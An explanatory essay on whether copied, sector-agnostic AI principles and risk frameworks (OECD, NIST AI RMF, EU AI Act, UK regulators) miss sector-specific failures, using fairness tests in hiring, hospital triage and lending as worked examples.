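# Copied AI Risk Checklists and Whether General Principles Miss Sector-Specific Failures

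## What AI principles, risk frameworks and incident databases are

Over the past decade, governments, companies, hospitals, banks and professional bodies have published documents on how to build and use artificial intelligence responsibly. The shortest are AI principles, which are general commitments to values such as fairness or transparency. Risk frameworks are longer and set out structured steps and categories for finding, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems. A checklist lists items that a user must confirm or answer before or while using a system. The best-known documents of each kind are sector-agnostic, meaning they apply unchanged in any industry, and many are very similar.

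People disagree about whether it matters that different organisations adopt the same AI principles. If a bank, a hospital and a recruitment agency all adopt the same statement on fairness, the statement may simply be right for all three, or perhaps none of them has thought about how AI goes wrong in its own line of work.

### Principles, and what they took from medicine

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted a set of AI principles in 2019 and revised it in 2024. In *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence*, the OECD calls the set the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It consists of five recommendations and five principles about values, which cover inclusive growth and well-being, human rights and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. The five principles are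 deliberately not about any particular industry. When it announced the revision, the OECD (2024) said their "general scope" keeps them applicable to AI developments around the world. By then they had 47 adherents, including the European Union.

The revision followed the spread of generative AI, which produces text and images, and the new version deals more directly with safety, privacy, intellectual property and the integrity of information. Some headings also got longer. According to *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation*, the principle once titled "Human centered values and fairness" now has a title that begins with the rule of law and human rights. People who test credit models probably would not have changed their tests because of the revision.

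Another family of AI principles comes from medicine. In 1979 the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which grouped the moral problems of medical care under four headings: respect for autonomy (patients decide for themselves), non-maleficence (do no harm), beneficence (do good) and justice (share benefits and burdens fairly). In 2018 Luciano Floridi and colleagues, working for a European forum called AI4People, compared six sets of AI principles, 47 principles in all, and found that most fitted under these headings. They added a fifth, "explicability", meaning that people should be able to understand how a system works and to tell who answers for it. They reasoned that the other four depend on it, since nobody can judge whether a system does good or harm without some idea of what it is doing.

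In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines based on respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, which is the AI4People list without beneficence. In 2020 the group turned the guidelines into a self-assessment checklist for organisations of any kind. A bank that used the checklist was therefore answering questions that trace back to a bioethics textbook.

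This family of general AI principles came from one sector, medicine, which is some evidence that principles can transfer between sectors. But only the headings transferred, not the consent forms, ethics committees and malpractice law that gave "autonomy" a definite meaning for doctors.

Text reuse means that several documents contain the same or nearly the same wording, which is more than sharing a heading. Researchers measure it by shared word sequences or by sentence similarity. Some reuse is open. The US government's risk framework, for instance, credits the OECD for its definition of an AI system, and the OECD's overview of its AI principles lists the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations among the users of the OECD definition. Sharing a definition in this way is better than each of them writing its own.

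Sociologists call the tendency of organisations in the same field to become similar "isomorphism". Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, who made the idea famous in 1983, attributed it to outside pressure, imitation under uncertainty, and shared professional norms. Near-identical AI checklists at two companies therefore don't prove that one copied the other, since the companies may have the same regulator or have hired the same consultants.

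### The NIST framework and its profiles

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023. Congress ordered the framework in a 2020 law, but organisations can choose whether to use it. It groups the work of managing AI risk into four functions, which are divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

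Suppose a hospital wants to buy a tool that ranks patients for follow-up calls. Under *govern*, it decides who is responsible for the tool, keeps an inventory of its AI systems and plans for what happens if a supplier's product fails. Under *map*, it writes down what the tool is for, who will use it, which laws and norms apply and who could be harmed. It should then know enough to decide whether to go ahead. Under *measure*, it tests the tool, before use and regularly afterwards, against seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. The tool should do its job accurately and consistently, put nobody in danger, and withstand attacks and mishaps. Staff should be able to find out how it was built and who answers for it, and to understand its output. The tool should also protect patients' privacy and be fair, which includes keeping harmful bias in check. Under *manage*, the hospital ranks the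 risks and decides whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one. *Govern* applies throughout the other three, and NIST expects users to repeat the process.

NIST says the actions in the framework "do not constitute a checklist", and users may choose only the subcategories that suit them. The framework sets no threshold for acceptable risk. NIST wants organisations to follow any rules their sector already has on this, and to set their own reasonable tolerance if there are none.

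NIST calls the framework "non-sector-specific" and "use-case agnostic", and its design aims largely explain why. The agency wanted a common language for AI risk that would work inside an organisation, between organisations and with the public, and a text useful for any AI technology in any sector. It also wanted a catalogue of outcomes, as opposed to "one-size-fits-all requirements", that could be used under any country's laws. These aims are sensible, but a text that has to apply to both a video-compression model and a cancer screen can name an outcome but can't give much detail on how to reach it. In 2023 NIST also left the question of how well the framework works to its own future evaluations.

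NIST addresses the framework's generality through profiles, which are versions of the framework adapted to one sector, technology or use. *AI RMF Profiles* describes several kinds. A use-case profile applies the framework's functions and categories to a particular setting, such as hiring or fair housing. A temporal profile describes how an organisation manages AI risk now or how it wants to, and comparing the two shows the gaps. A cross-sectoral profile covers a technology or business process that many industries share. NIST does not provide a template for any of them.

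A profile can adapt the framework without addressing sector-specific problems. NIST's generative AI profile of July 2024, by Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, narrows the framework to one technology but is designed to apply across industries. Versions for particular industries have been slower to appear. A public-private group that works with the US Treasury has produced a version for financial firms with 230 control objectives, and the law firm Cooley summarised that version in *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

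NIST has not replaced the 2023 text, but through the summer of 2026 its web pages described version 1.0 as under revision. A notice above NIST's online *Executive Summary* gives part of the reason. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That could affect the framework's structure, since one of the six govern categories is about workforce diversity and a measure subcategory is about environmental impact. On 29 September 2026 President Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The lawyer Jennifer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. NIST's long-standing topic page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), still lists the AI Risk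 Management Framework by its old name.

Organisations that want something to show a customer often turn to a management standard instead. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023 by the two international standards bodies in its name, sets requirements for an "AI management system": a policy, assigned roles, risk assessments, internal audits and a procedure for fixing problems found in the audits. An outside auditor can certify an organisation against this standard, but not against the NIST framework. The certificate covers the organisation's processes, not the accuracy or fairness of any particular model. Like the NIST framework, the standard is not specific to any sector.

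### Nominal and operational coverage

A failure mode is a specific way in which a system, or the people and processes around it, goes wrong. A document has nominal coverage of a failure mode if it contains a category that includes the failure, and operational coverage if it contains instructions on what to check to find or prevent it. Arguments about general principles often go unresolved because one side means nominal coverage and the other means operational coverage.

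Take the item "ensure the system is fair", and give it to a recruiter, a hospital and a lender.

The recruiter would typically compare selection rates, the share of applicants from each group who pass the software's screen. Under an old American rule of thumb, a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's is a warning sign. If 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women pass, the ratio is 0.6, which is below that threshold, and the recruiter would need to explain the gap.

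Suppose the hospital applies the recruiter's test to its tool for ranking patients. In group A, 100 of 1,000 patients need a follow-up call, and in group B, 200 of 1,000 do. The tool picks 100 patients from each group, so the selection rates are identical, the ratio is 1.0, and the hospital ticks the item. Yet the tool may have found every patient in need in group A, and it can have found at most half of those in group B. The hospital should have compared missed cases. It also needs to know whether its records of who was ill are equally good for both groups, because if they aren't, the comparison will leave out some missed cases.

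The lender, by contrast, has to compare applicants with a similar ability to repay, look at interest rates as well as approvals, and watch for inputs, such as postcode, that can stand in for race. It learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it cannot directly see how many of its refusals were mistakes.

The item "ensure the system is fair" covers failures in all three, but only in name, because nothing in it would have stopped the hospital from running the wrong test.

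The NIST framework falls somewhere in between. Its fairness subcategory, Measure 2.11, calls for evaluating the fairness and bias issues identified during mapping and documenting the results, so the evaluation depends on what the mapping identified. NIST acknowledges that standards of fairness "may shift depending on application", and other subcategories call for people with domain expertise and for tests in conditions close to those of actual use. A hospital that followed all of this carefully would likely come to examine missed cases, but a hurried one could document its perfect ratio and still be in line with the framework on paper.

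### Where the records of failures come from

Finding out whether such gaps cause harm requires records of what has gone wrong. An AI incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Several public collections of incidents exist, with different criteria for what counts as one.

Of these databases, researchers have studied the AI Incident Database most closely. Sean McGregor started it on the model of aviation safety records. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes how it collects reports. Anyone can submit one through a public web form, editors review it, and almost all the material is news and trade journalism. Each incident groups between one and 58 reports on the same event. On 10 March 2025 the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Most submitters have sent in only one report, while a handful have sent in hundreds,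 and the most prolific are or were editors of the database. Since 2023 the editors have also tagged official responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of new incidents have one. A typical entry therefore contains what journalists could find out, without the investigators' report that would follow an air crash, and the choice of incidents depends partly on which failures the press covers.

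The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository also takes submissions from the public and relies mainly on press coverage. The OECD's own monitor detects incidents by tracking reputable news media.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that definitions of an AI incident differ in which events they count. If the hospital's tool puts a patient with chest pain at the bottom of the list and a nurse notices in time, the case qualifies for the AI Incident Database, which accepts an alleged "near harm event". It also qualifies for AIAAIC, which accepts potential harm, provided that the event becomes public. It isn't an incident under the OECD definition, because no harm followed; the OECD classifies such cases separately as hazards. Nor is it a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act, which requires that harm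 has happened. There is also no agreed way to count incidents. If fifty hospitals use the same faulty tool, that might be one incident or fifty, and any comparison between sectors depends on which count is used.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, built by Peter Slattery and colleagues, collects risks from published documents. The first version, in 2024, had 777 risks from 43 existing frameworks and taxonomies. The repository sorts each risk by cause (whether a human or an AI brings it about, on purpose or not, before or after deployment) and by subject, with seven domains and 24 subdomains. The domains are discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and the safety failures and limitations of AI systems themselves. Sidhu and colleagues trace the subject domains to an earlier taxonomy of language-model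 risks, and the sorting by cause to an earlier taxonomy of pathways to dangerous AI.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker applies the same categories to recorded incidents, and the AI Incident Database hosts them alongside other schemes, though no single scheme yet covers every entry there. Neither of the MIT taxonomies sorts by industry. A case of a lender rejecting good borrowers from one ethnic group and a case of recruiting software screening out women would both be classified under the unfair discrimination subdomain. Because the repository is compiled from other frameworks, it would also miss any failure that all of those frameworks overlooked.

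## The case that general principles miss how AI fails in each sector

Critics of general AI principles rarely object to the principles themselves, since hardly anyone is against fairness or safety. Their complaint is that a hospital or a bank can adopt the same short text as everybody else, work through it in good faith, and learn nothing about how its own systems are likely to go wrong. Several writers have contributed parts of this argument. In its strongest form it goes like this:

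1. Organisations reuse AI principles and checklists with little adaptation.
2. AI systems often fail through mechanisms particular to one domain, such as the way hospitals record illness.
3. A general item, such as "ensure the system is fair", does not lead its user to the mechanism.
4. So an organisation can complete the list and still miss the failure.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about general items. If "ensure the system is fair" led a hospital to examine its missed cases, copying the item would be harmless and would save work. A hospital that wrote the same item itself would be no better off if the item didn't prompt that examination. Copying matters mostly as a sign that nobody asked what tends to go wrong locally.

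### Reuse with little adaptation

Google and the software consultancy Futurice both promised in their AI principles to avoid "creating or reinforcing" bias. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) quotes both promises and finds that some firms went no further than commitments of this sort. Others went further. SAP proposed a steering committee and an advisory panel, and IBM gave its employees questions to work through. But a steering committee isn't specific to an industry either.

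Government documents can also lack detail about sectors. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) compares American federal documents on AI with experts' ratings of how vulnerable each sector is. Most of the documents contain at most a few sentences on governing AI in the sectors concerned. The experts rated finance and insurance extremely vulnerable in 17 of 24 risk categories, yet fewer than 30% of the documents on each broad area of risk mention finance. However, the comparison covers only documents about AI. American policy deliberately leaves a good deal to sector regulators, and banks must also follow older rules that never mention AI.

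Comparing the text of the checklists could refute the claim about reuse. If hospitals, banks and recruiters used the same headings but told their staff to run different tests, they would have adapted the most important part.

### Failures particular to a domain

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that American health care is so fragmented and focused on billing that some medical prediction tasks are practically impossible. Patient records there contain errors and gaps. When IBM worked on leukaemia records with the cancer centre MD Anderson, its system could not reliably extract time-dependent information, such as the order of a patient's therapies, which fragmented doctors' notes are especially likely to mix up. An engineer told to use accurate data might check for empty fields and never learn that a diagnosis code can reflect what an insurer will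 pay for.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people who design, study or govern software for detecting human trafficking. They point to earlier research showing that features of escort advertisements which developers treat as signs of trafficking also occur in advertisements for consensual sex work. Common indicators of forced labour also appear in ordinary job advertisements for migrants. Official data include only identified victims, so developers have no good way to count the victims their systems miss.

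These mechanisms look similar when compared, though. In both cases the data stand in for something the developer cannot observe, much as a lender cannot observe whether the people it refused would have repaid. Raji and her co-authors themselves sort failures into kinds that do not depend on industry. The claim about domains would be seriously weakened if a short set of general mechanisms covered most failures in every sector, and outsiders who knew only that set found the faults as often as insiders did. Critics can reply that somebody still has to know about billing codes or escort advertisements to answer a question like "do these data measure what we want to predict?" That seems right, but it is less convincing that people need this knowledge to ask the question, and a checklist is mainly there to make them ask.

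Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviews also suggest that a sector may be too broad a unit for a checklist. Police investigators and survivor-support groups both work against trafficking, but investigators tend to think first of detection and evidence, while support groups tend to think first of safety and care. A single checklist for anti-trafficking AI might suit neither.

### Principles as reminders

The best-known argument that principles don't guide action is older than AI ethics. In 1990 the philosophers K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert attacked the four principles of biomedical ethics, which later supplied most of the headings for AI principles. They coined the word "principlism" for the use of principles in place of both moral theory and particular moral rules. At best, they wrote, such principles "operate primarily as checklists naming issues worth remembering" (quoted in Dale 2023, *A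 Critique of Principlism*).

Annoni (2026) sets out the reasoning behind this in *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics*. A genuine principle is shorthand for a theory. Mill's principle of utility, for example, summarises utilitarianism, so anyone unsure what the principle requires can work it out from the theory. The four medical principles have no single theory behind them. Autonomy echoes Kant, beneficence Mill, justice Rawls, and non-maleficence Gert himself. If a patient refuses a blood transfusion that would save her life, respect for autonomy favours accepting the refusal and beneficence favours treating her, and the doctor has no shared theory to consult to settle the conflict. Gert and Clouser, later writing with Charles Culver, concluded that the principles help "only when no guide is needed".

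The usual reply is that people are supposed to specify principles locally, narrowing them until they yield a rule for the case. Gert and his colleagues thought this made matters worse, because each institution would specify "autonomy" differently. Nobody could know what it required from one place to the next, and there would be no impartial way to tell a good specification from a self-serving one.

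AI principles share both weaknesses. Heuser, Steil and Salloch (2025), in *AI Ethics beyond Principles*, apply the critique to AI in health care and conclude that connecting principles to cases requires judgment or a procedure as well as a list. Medical AI also falls under two sets of principles, and AI guidelines give much less space to autonomy than medical ethics does, so a developer and a doctor in the same hospital may start from different priorities. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) makes a similar point about engineers, who can know that human oversight matters without knowing who should do it or at what stage.

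However, Clouser and Gert only partly support the sector-specific case. They wanted one moral system for everyone, with rules such as "do not kill", and believed it would settle most ordinary cases. They were also worried about moral disagreement, but the hospital that compared selection rates and overlooked its missed cases faced no moral dilemma. It had chosen the wrong measurement, and a unified moral theory would not have helped it choose a better one. The sector-specific case can still use their point that a list of topics reminds people of an issue without telling them what to do about it. Annoni comes closer to the sector view, arguing that medical ethics also needs duties specific to professional roles.

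### What medicine has besides principles

If principles are only reminders, their strong influence in medicine is puzzling. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, attributes that influence to four things that medicine has and AI development lacks.

Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first, whereas a company's developers work for shareholders and have no equivalent of a patient. Doctors also have a long professional history. The American Medical Association's code dealt only with professional conduct in 1847 but is now a highly detailed document covering many practices and technologies, while the codes of the main computing associations are short and theoretical.

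Medicine also has tested methods for turning principles into practice, such as ethics committees that assess difficult cases. Clinicians seldom invoke the principles directly because hospital policies already incorporate them. A negligent doctor can be sued for malpractice or lose their licence. Software engineers mostly don't need a licence, and being expelled from a professional association doesn't stop them from working.

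Mittelstadt infers that developers have to decide for themselves what words like "fair" mean, although people have good reasons for their conflicting views of fairness. People can then agree on the word without noticing that they disagree about what to build.

Mittelstadt's argument explains a lot, but it compares medicine with AI development. A hospital that buys a triage tool does have doctors, committees and malpractice law, though its doctors and committees may never get to examine the tool. The contrast has also weakened since 2019, at least on paper, because the EU's AI Act will impose legal duties on providers of high-risk systems once those provisions apply. The argument could also be read as a case for better institutions rather than for rewording the principles. Still, medicine's institutions worked out much of what its principles required case by case, and a copied list lacks that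 detail. Mittelstadt called for sector-specific and case-specific guidelines based on studies of real systems.

### Systems that do not work

Raji and her co-authors argue that people who write about AI ethics tend to assume that the system works, and so worry about malicious uses or how to win the public's trust. They note that the OECD's principles include robustness but no explicit expectation of basic performance. Auditors of hiring tools mostly check the four-fifths rule and rarely ask whether the tool's predictions are valid. Yet a tool that picked applicants by lottery would almost always pass the four-fifths rule, given enough applicants.

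To show that such failures matter, the researchers started from more than 800 cases in the AIAAIC repository and kept 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which a supposedly AI or data-driven technology had caused harm by failing. They tagged these cases repeatedly until four groups emerged: impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and false or misleading claims about what a product can do.

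One example is a British case about cheating in English-language tests. Voice-recognition checks led the testing company to classify 58% of 58,459 tests as "invalid" and another 39% as "questionable". The Home Office lacked the expertise to validate these results but began cancelling visas anyway. In another case, Idaho used a formula to limit assistance for disabled people, though its makers had discarded two-thirds of the underlying records because of errors. The staff who heard appeals felt unqualified to question the formula. A privacy review would not have exposed either fault, because finding them required testing whether the outputs were right.

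The 283 cases show that these failures are numerous and varied. They can't show what share of AI harm comes from broken systems, because the researchers picked cases in which the system was broken, and drew them from a collection that relies mainly on press reports. The cases also predate today's far more capable models, but a better model would not by itself give Idaho's appeal staff the authority to overrule it.

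This may not count against general principles, since a missing item is easy to add and NIST's 2023 framework does include accuracy and consistency among its characteristics. Raji and colleagues acknowledged that US Food and Drug Administration guidance and parts of the draft AI Act already strongly emphasized performance. The best support for the sector view here is that "working" means something different in each sector. For a sepsis alarm it includes warning doctors early enough to act, and for a credit model it includes predicting who will default. A general list can require evidence that a system works, but someone who knows the job has to decide what counts as evidence.

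### What people do with a general list

An experiment could refute the claim that general checklist items don't lead people to the mechanism behind a failure. Reviewers would examine a system with a known fault typical of its sector, some using a general list, some a sector list and some no list. If those with the general list did about as well as those with the sector list, and clearly better than those with no list, the claim would be false.

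Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a related study in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI stands for "responsible AI"). They asked 29 practitioners to look for harms in their own projects, using two parts of Microsoft's general assessment template. Everyone did one part unaided. For the other part, participants saw two AI-written stories of possible harm, either plain ones or ones that the researchers' system had made concrete, severe and surprising. People who saw the plain stories found on average 0.3 categories of harm that they hadn't already named, while those who saw the vivid stories found 1.4. The vivid-story group also spent about 17 minutes on the task, compared with 8 for the plain-story group.

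So people knew, or could work out, more than the template alone drew from them. But the study doesn't show that the template fell short because it lacked sector knowledge. Both kinds of story were about the participant's own kind of system, and the plain ones scored slightly higher for relevance in a separate rating. The plain stories were much less concrete, and that seems to have mattered more than relevance. The researchers also counted the harms people named but didn't establish which ones the systems would really cause.

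Before the experiment, Nahar and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing one technology organisation, whose governance team provided templates, training and coaching. A data scientist skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team filled in its templates afterwards, only to show clients that it had complied. This is good evidence, from one workplace, that people can complete a list without thinking, but a sector-specific list would fail with careless people too. The four-step argument depends on cases where a careful user still misses the failure, like the hospital with its perfect ratio.

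One such case shows that a general checklist can miss a sector-specific failure, but how often this happens is much harder to establish. The critics would be wrong that it happens often if organisations that had completed a general checklist had clearly fewer sector-typical failures than similar organisations that hadn't, and if better management didn't explain the difference. Incident databases are poor evidence on this question because entries based on news reports seldom include the checklist the organisation filled in beforehand, and a fault that a checklist caught in time may never make the news.

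### Deliberate vagueness

Defenders of general principles can object that the vagueness is intentional. A document that names values can last longer than one that names particular techniques and tests, because those go out of date. The OECD's 2019 principles needed only revision after generative AI arrived, whereas tests written for the image classifiers of 2019 would have been little use to a company deploying a chatbot. Vagueness also lets people who disagree use the same text. *Compassionate Principlism* (Braus, 2024) quotes the bioethicist Raanan Gillon, who considers it a "major advantage" that the four medical principles come with no fixed order of priority.

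However, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who helped write the European Commission's guidelines as a member of its expert group, called them "lukewarm" and "deliberately vague", according to *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (2026). Mittelstadt says that vague terms at best leave room to fit requirements to the context and at worst hide a disagreement.

The objection does undermine one inference that critics draw too quickly, that a vague text must have a careless or cynical author. Schiff and colleagues also prefer a charitable reading, in which a company's motives mix real ethical concern with public relations. But the objection doesn't answer the claim that a general item fails to lead its user to the mechanism. If anything, it supports that claim, since it explains why the detail is missing. Detailed guidance also doesn't have to become obsolete. The American Medical Association's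 code became more specific over more than 150 years of changing medicine because the profession kept revising it. An AI principle can stay short and durable, provided that someone writes specific tests under it and replaces them when they go out of date.

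## The case for common principles, and the case that enforcement matters more than wording

Defenders of common AI principles can accept most of what the critics say, including that "ensure the system is fair" doesn't tell a hospital to count its missed cases. They see the general item as a base to which someone who knows hospitals must add detail. Others think enforcement matters much more than wording. They expect any checklist to achieve little unless someone checks the answers and has the power to stop a bad system.

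### Reasons for a common base

One reason for common principles is that many failures recur across sectors. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission, gave an example in February 2026 to the parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights' inquiry, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). The tax authority, HMRC, had used AI to look for people who claimed child benefit after leaving the country. She said that in 63% of those cases, the people had not left for good. Some might have come home across the land border from Ireland, and others had never taken their flight.

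HMRC used travel records as a proxy for emigration, much as a hospital can use billing codes as a proxy for illness. A general list could have prompted HMRC to ask whether its data measured the right thing, but answering that question took knowledge of the Irish border. Defenders of common principles have this division of labour in mind, with general principles raising the question and specific knowledge answering it. However, one example can't show how many failures are of this kind, and outsiders may notice the recurring ones more easily.

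Shared terms also help suppliers and regulators work together. A company that sells one prediction model to a bank, an insurer and a hospital could document it once, instead of three times under three definitions of "explainable". *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) describes how a common rule could become specific enough to apply to a product. A law requires AI to be fair, a standard sets out what fairness involves, an assessment procedure fixes how to test for it, researchers and companies supply the tools and metrics, and an auditor certifies the result. A common procedure lets auditors compare systems and helps one regulator understand a report written for another.

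Agarwal and Nene tried out their scheme by mapping existing documents on fairness and on incident reporting onto it. This showed where layers were missing, but it couldn't show whether a system that passed through all five would be fairer. The layers also narrow mainly by topic, from AI in general down to fairness, and not by industry, so a bank and a hospital could end up with the same test at the bottom layer.

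General rules can also cover uses that no sector regulator oversees. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the British communications regulator, told the human rights inquiry that rapid AI deployment produces cases at the edge of Ofcom's remit or outside it, such as some chatbots and image generators. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, an expert witness at an earlier session pointed out that education regulators have no explicit remit over technology in schools. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law wherever anyone processes personal data, so it can act on a school's software as well as a bank's. Critics of general principles will find this hard to answer, because some sectors have nobody responsible for writing a checklist.

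### Specification

Bioethicists use the term "specification" for adding local detail to a general principle. The philosopher Henry Richardson proposed it in 1990. Beauchamp and Childress took it up in later editions of their textbook, and it became the standard reply to critics such as Clouser and Gert.

Philosophers had mostly assumed that a moral rule applies to a case in one of two ways. Either the rule settles the case by deduction, which fails when two rules conflict, or someone weighs the rules against each other, which leaves little for anyone else to check. Richardson suggested specifying the rule, which means adding clauses about who must do what, to whom, when and how, so that anything satisfying the narrower rule also satisfies the original. For example, Beauchamp and Childress start from respect for patients' autonomy. One way to specify it is to say that doctors should follow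 a patient's advance directive once she can no longer decide for herself.

A hospital can treat fairness the same way. "Ensure the system is fair" might become a requirement, "the triage tool must not miss a larger share of patients in need in one group than in another", and then a procedure, "every quarter, check that illness records are equally complete for each group, then compare the share of patients in need whom the tool missed in each". An analyst could carry out the procedure without further instructions.

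However, the recruiter's comparison of selection rates is also a specification of "be fair", and the word "fair" doesn't rule out a hospital adopting it. Richardson argues that a good specification is coherent, meaning that it fits with, and helps make sense of, the other norms people accept on reflection. A hospital presumably wants a fair triage tool so that ill people get care whatever group they belong to, and equal selection rates don't secure that. This test doesn't fully answer Gert's worry about self-serving specifications, since an institution can be coherent and still favour itself.

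A critic may also ask what the principle adds if the local clauses already tell staff what to do. Mostly it explains the purpose of those clauses. Staff who know that the quarterly comparison is meant to protect fairness can tell when it no longer does, for instance because the hospital now uses the tool on different patients. But someone has to work out what the principle requires in each setting, and until they do, it is only a reminder. The defence of common principles therefore depends on who is responsible for that work and whether they do it.

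### Britain: five principles for existing regulators

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper setting out five AI principles for every sector: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The government created no AI regulator and proposed no immediate legislation. It left existing regulators to work out what the principles meant in their own industries, so the medicines regulator, for example, would decide what safety meant for diagnostic software.

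The UK government's *Implementing the UK’s AI regulatory principles* (2024) described the principles as voluntary and let regulators decide how to consider them. Ministers asked key regulators to publish their approach by 30 April 2024, including an analysis of AI risks in their sectors and their ability to deal with them. The UK government's *Regulators’ strategic approaches to AI* lists 13 regulators that did so, including the Bank of England, the nuclear regulator and the exams regulator. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *Artificial intelligence* (2024), found "wide variation" in how engaged regulators were. Mondaq's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), which carries the same review, names the energy regulator, Ofgem, as one that was only beginning its work.

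Banking shows what the policy could produce at its best. Breeden and Woods (2026), two deputy governors of the Bank of England, described the work of the Bank's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) in a letter to ministers. In 2023 the PRA issued principles for how banks should manage the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. The principles cover models built with any technology but deliberately include factors relevant to AI. The PRA later discussed with banks' chief risk officers how to apply them to machine learning. The subjects included sorting models into tiers, independent validation, and overfitting, which happens when a model learns quirks of its past data that won't recur.

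A bank's model validators can act on advice that detailed, which is good evidence that a sector regulator can write useful guidance. There is less reason to think the five common principles prompted it, because it grew out of banking's own discipline of model risk and the PRA had consulted on its principles in 2022, before the white paper.

By 2026 the five principles had become less prominent. In January, Kendall and Kyle (2026), in *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*, asked regulators to publish AI plans by May and to report every year on how they had enabled innovation and growth. The two ministers' departments sent slightly different versions of the letter to 19 regulators. It doesn't name the principles, but it calls for guidance on how "existing rules" apply to uses of AI in each regulator's remit. This is still specification, but it starts from each regulator's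 own rules instead of the principles. The ICO (2026) responded at the end of May with plans for the next 12 months, and the PRA said it was keeping its technology-agnostic approach under review.

In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), noted that no single body co-ordinates AI regulation, and recommended an AI Bill and a new regulator. The government replied on 20 November, emphasising the existing specialist regulators. Ten days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, indicated that countries should agree on common principles before Britain legislates further, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government has set no timetable for a bill.

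Two peers in a June House of Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026) supported common principles but disagreed about whether the principles should have the force of law. One, a member of the previous government, wanted existing regulators to apply shared principles and opposed a single AI regulator. The other wanted a "cross-sector, principles-based" bill immediately.

### The EU AI Act: named uses, common duties

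The European Union gave its general rules legal force. Its AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses outright and places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, which it identifies partly by sector. An annex lists particular high-risk uses, including filtering job applications and assessing whether a person is creditworthy. AI is also high-risk in certain products that already need an outside safety assessment under other EU law, including many medical devices.

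The Act sets largely the same duties for all the uses it names. The provider of a hiring tool, a credit model or a diagnostic device must run a risk management process, govern its data, and write technical documentation and instructions for the buyer. The system must keep logs, allow human oversight and be suitably accurate, robust and secure. Some duties differ by sector. An employer has to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and a lender has to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. Training data must also suit the setting where the provider intends the system to work, which a hospital could fairly read as a reason to look at how it records illness.

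Still, the Act names the sector but not its typical failures. A lender must examine its data for bias, but the Act doesn't mention the applicants the lender refused. Technical standards are supposed to supply this detail, but the European standards bodies have been writing them mainly to apply across all sectors.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties for the listed uses, including hiring and credit, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. Until the duties apply, nobody can say whether legal force makes these general duties work better than Britain's voluntary principles did.

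### Compliance as display

People who put enforcement first can cite older evidence. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law, which banned discrimination at work but did not make clear what employers had to do to comply. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Edelman called these symbolic structures, since they display a commitment to the law whether or not they change who gets hired and promoted. She and her colleagues later found that judges increasingly treated these structures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law. Employers had therefore helped to define compliance, an effect Edelman called legal endogeneity.

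*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) describes how the legal scholar Ari Waldman extended this account to privacy. European data protection law lets a company process personal data for its "legitimate interests" but barely describes what those are, so company lawyers get the first chance to define them. Courts may begin by mentioning a company's privacy procedures, then treat them as relevant, and finally defer to them.

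AI checklists seem well suited to the same process. A regulator unsure what "fair" requires of a credit model may readily accept an ethics board and a completed template, especially if every competitor uses the same template. So far this is an extrapolation from employment and privacy law, because courts have considered few AI checklists.

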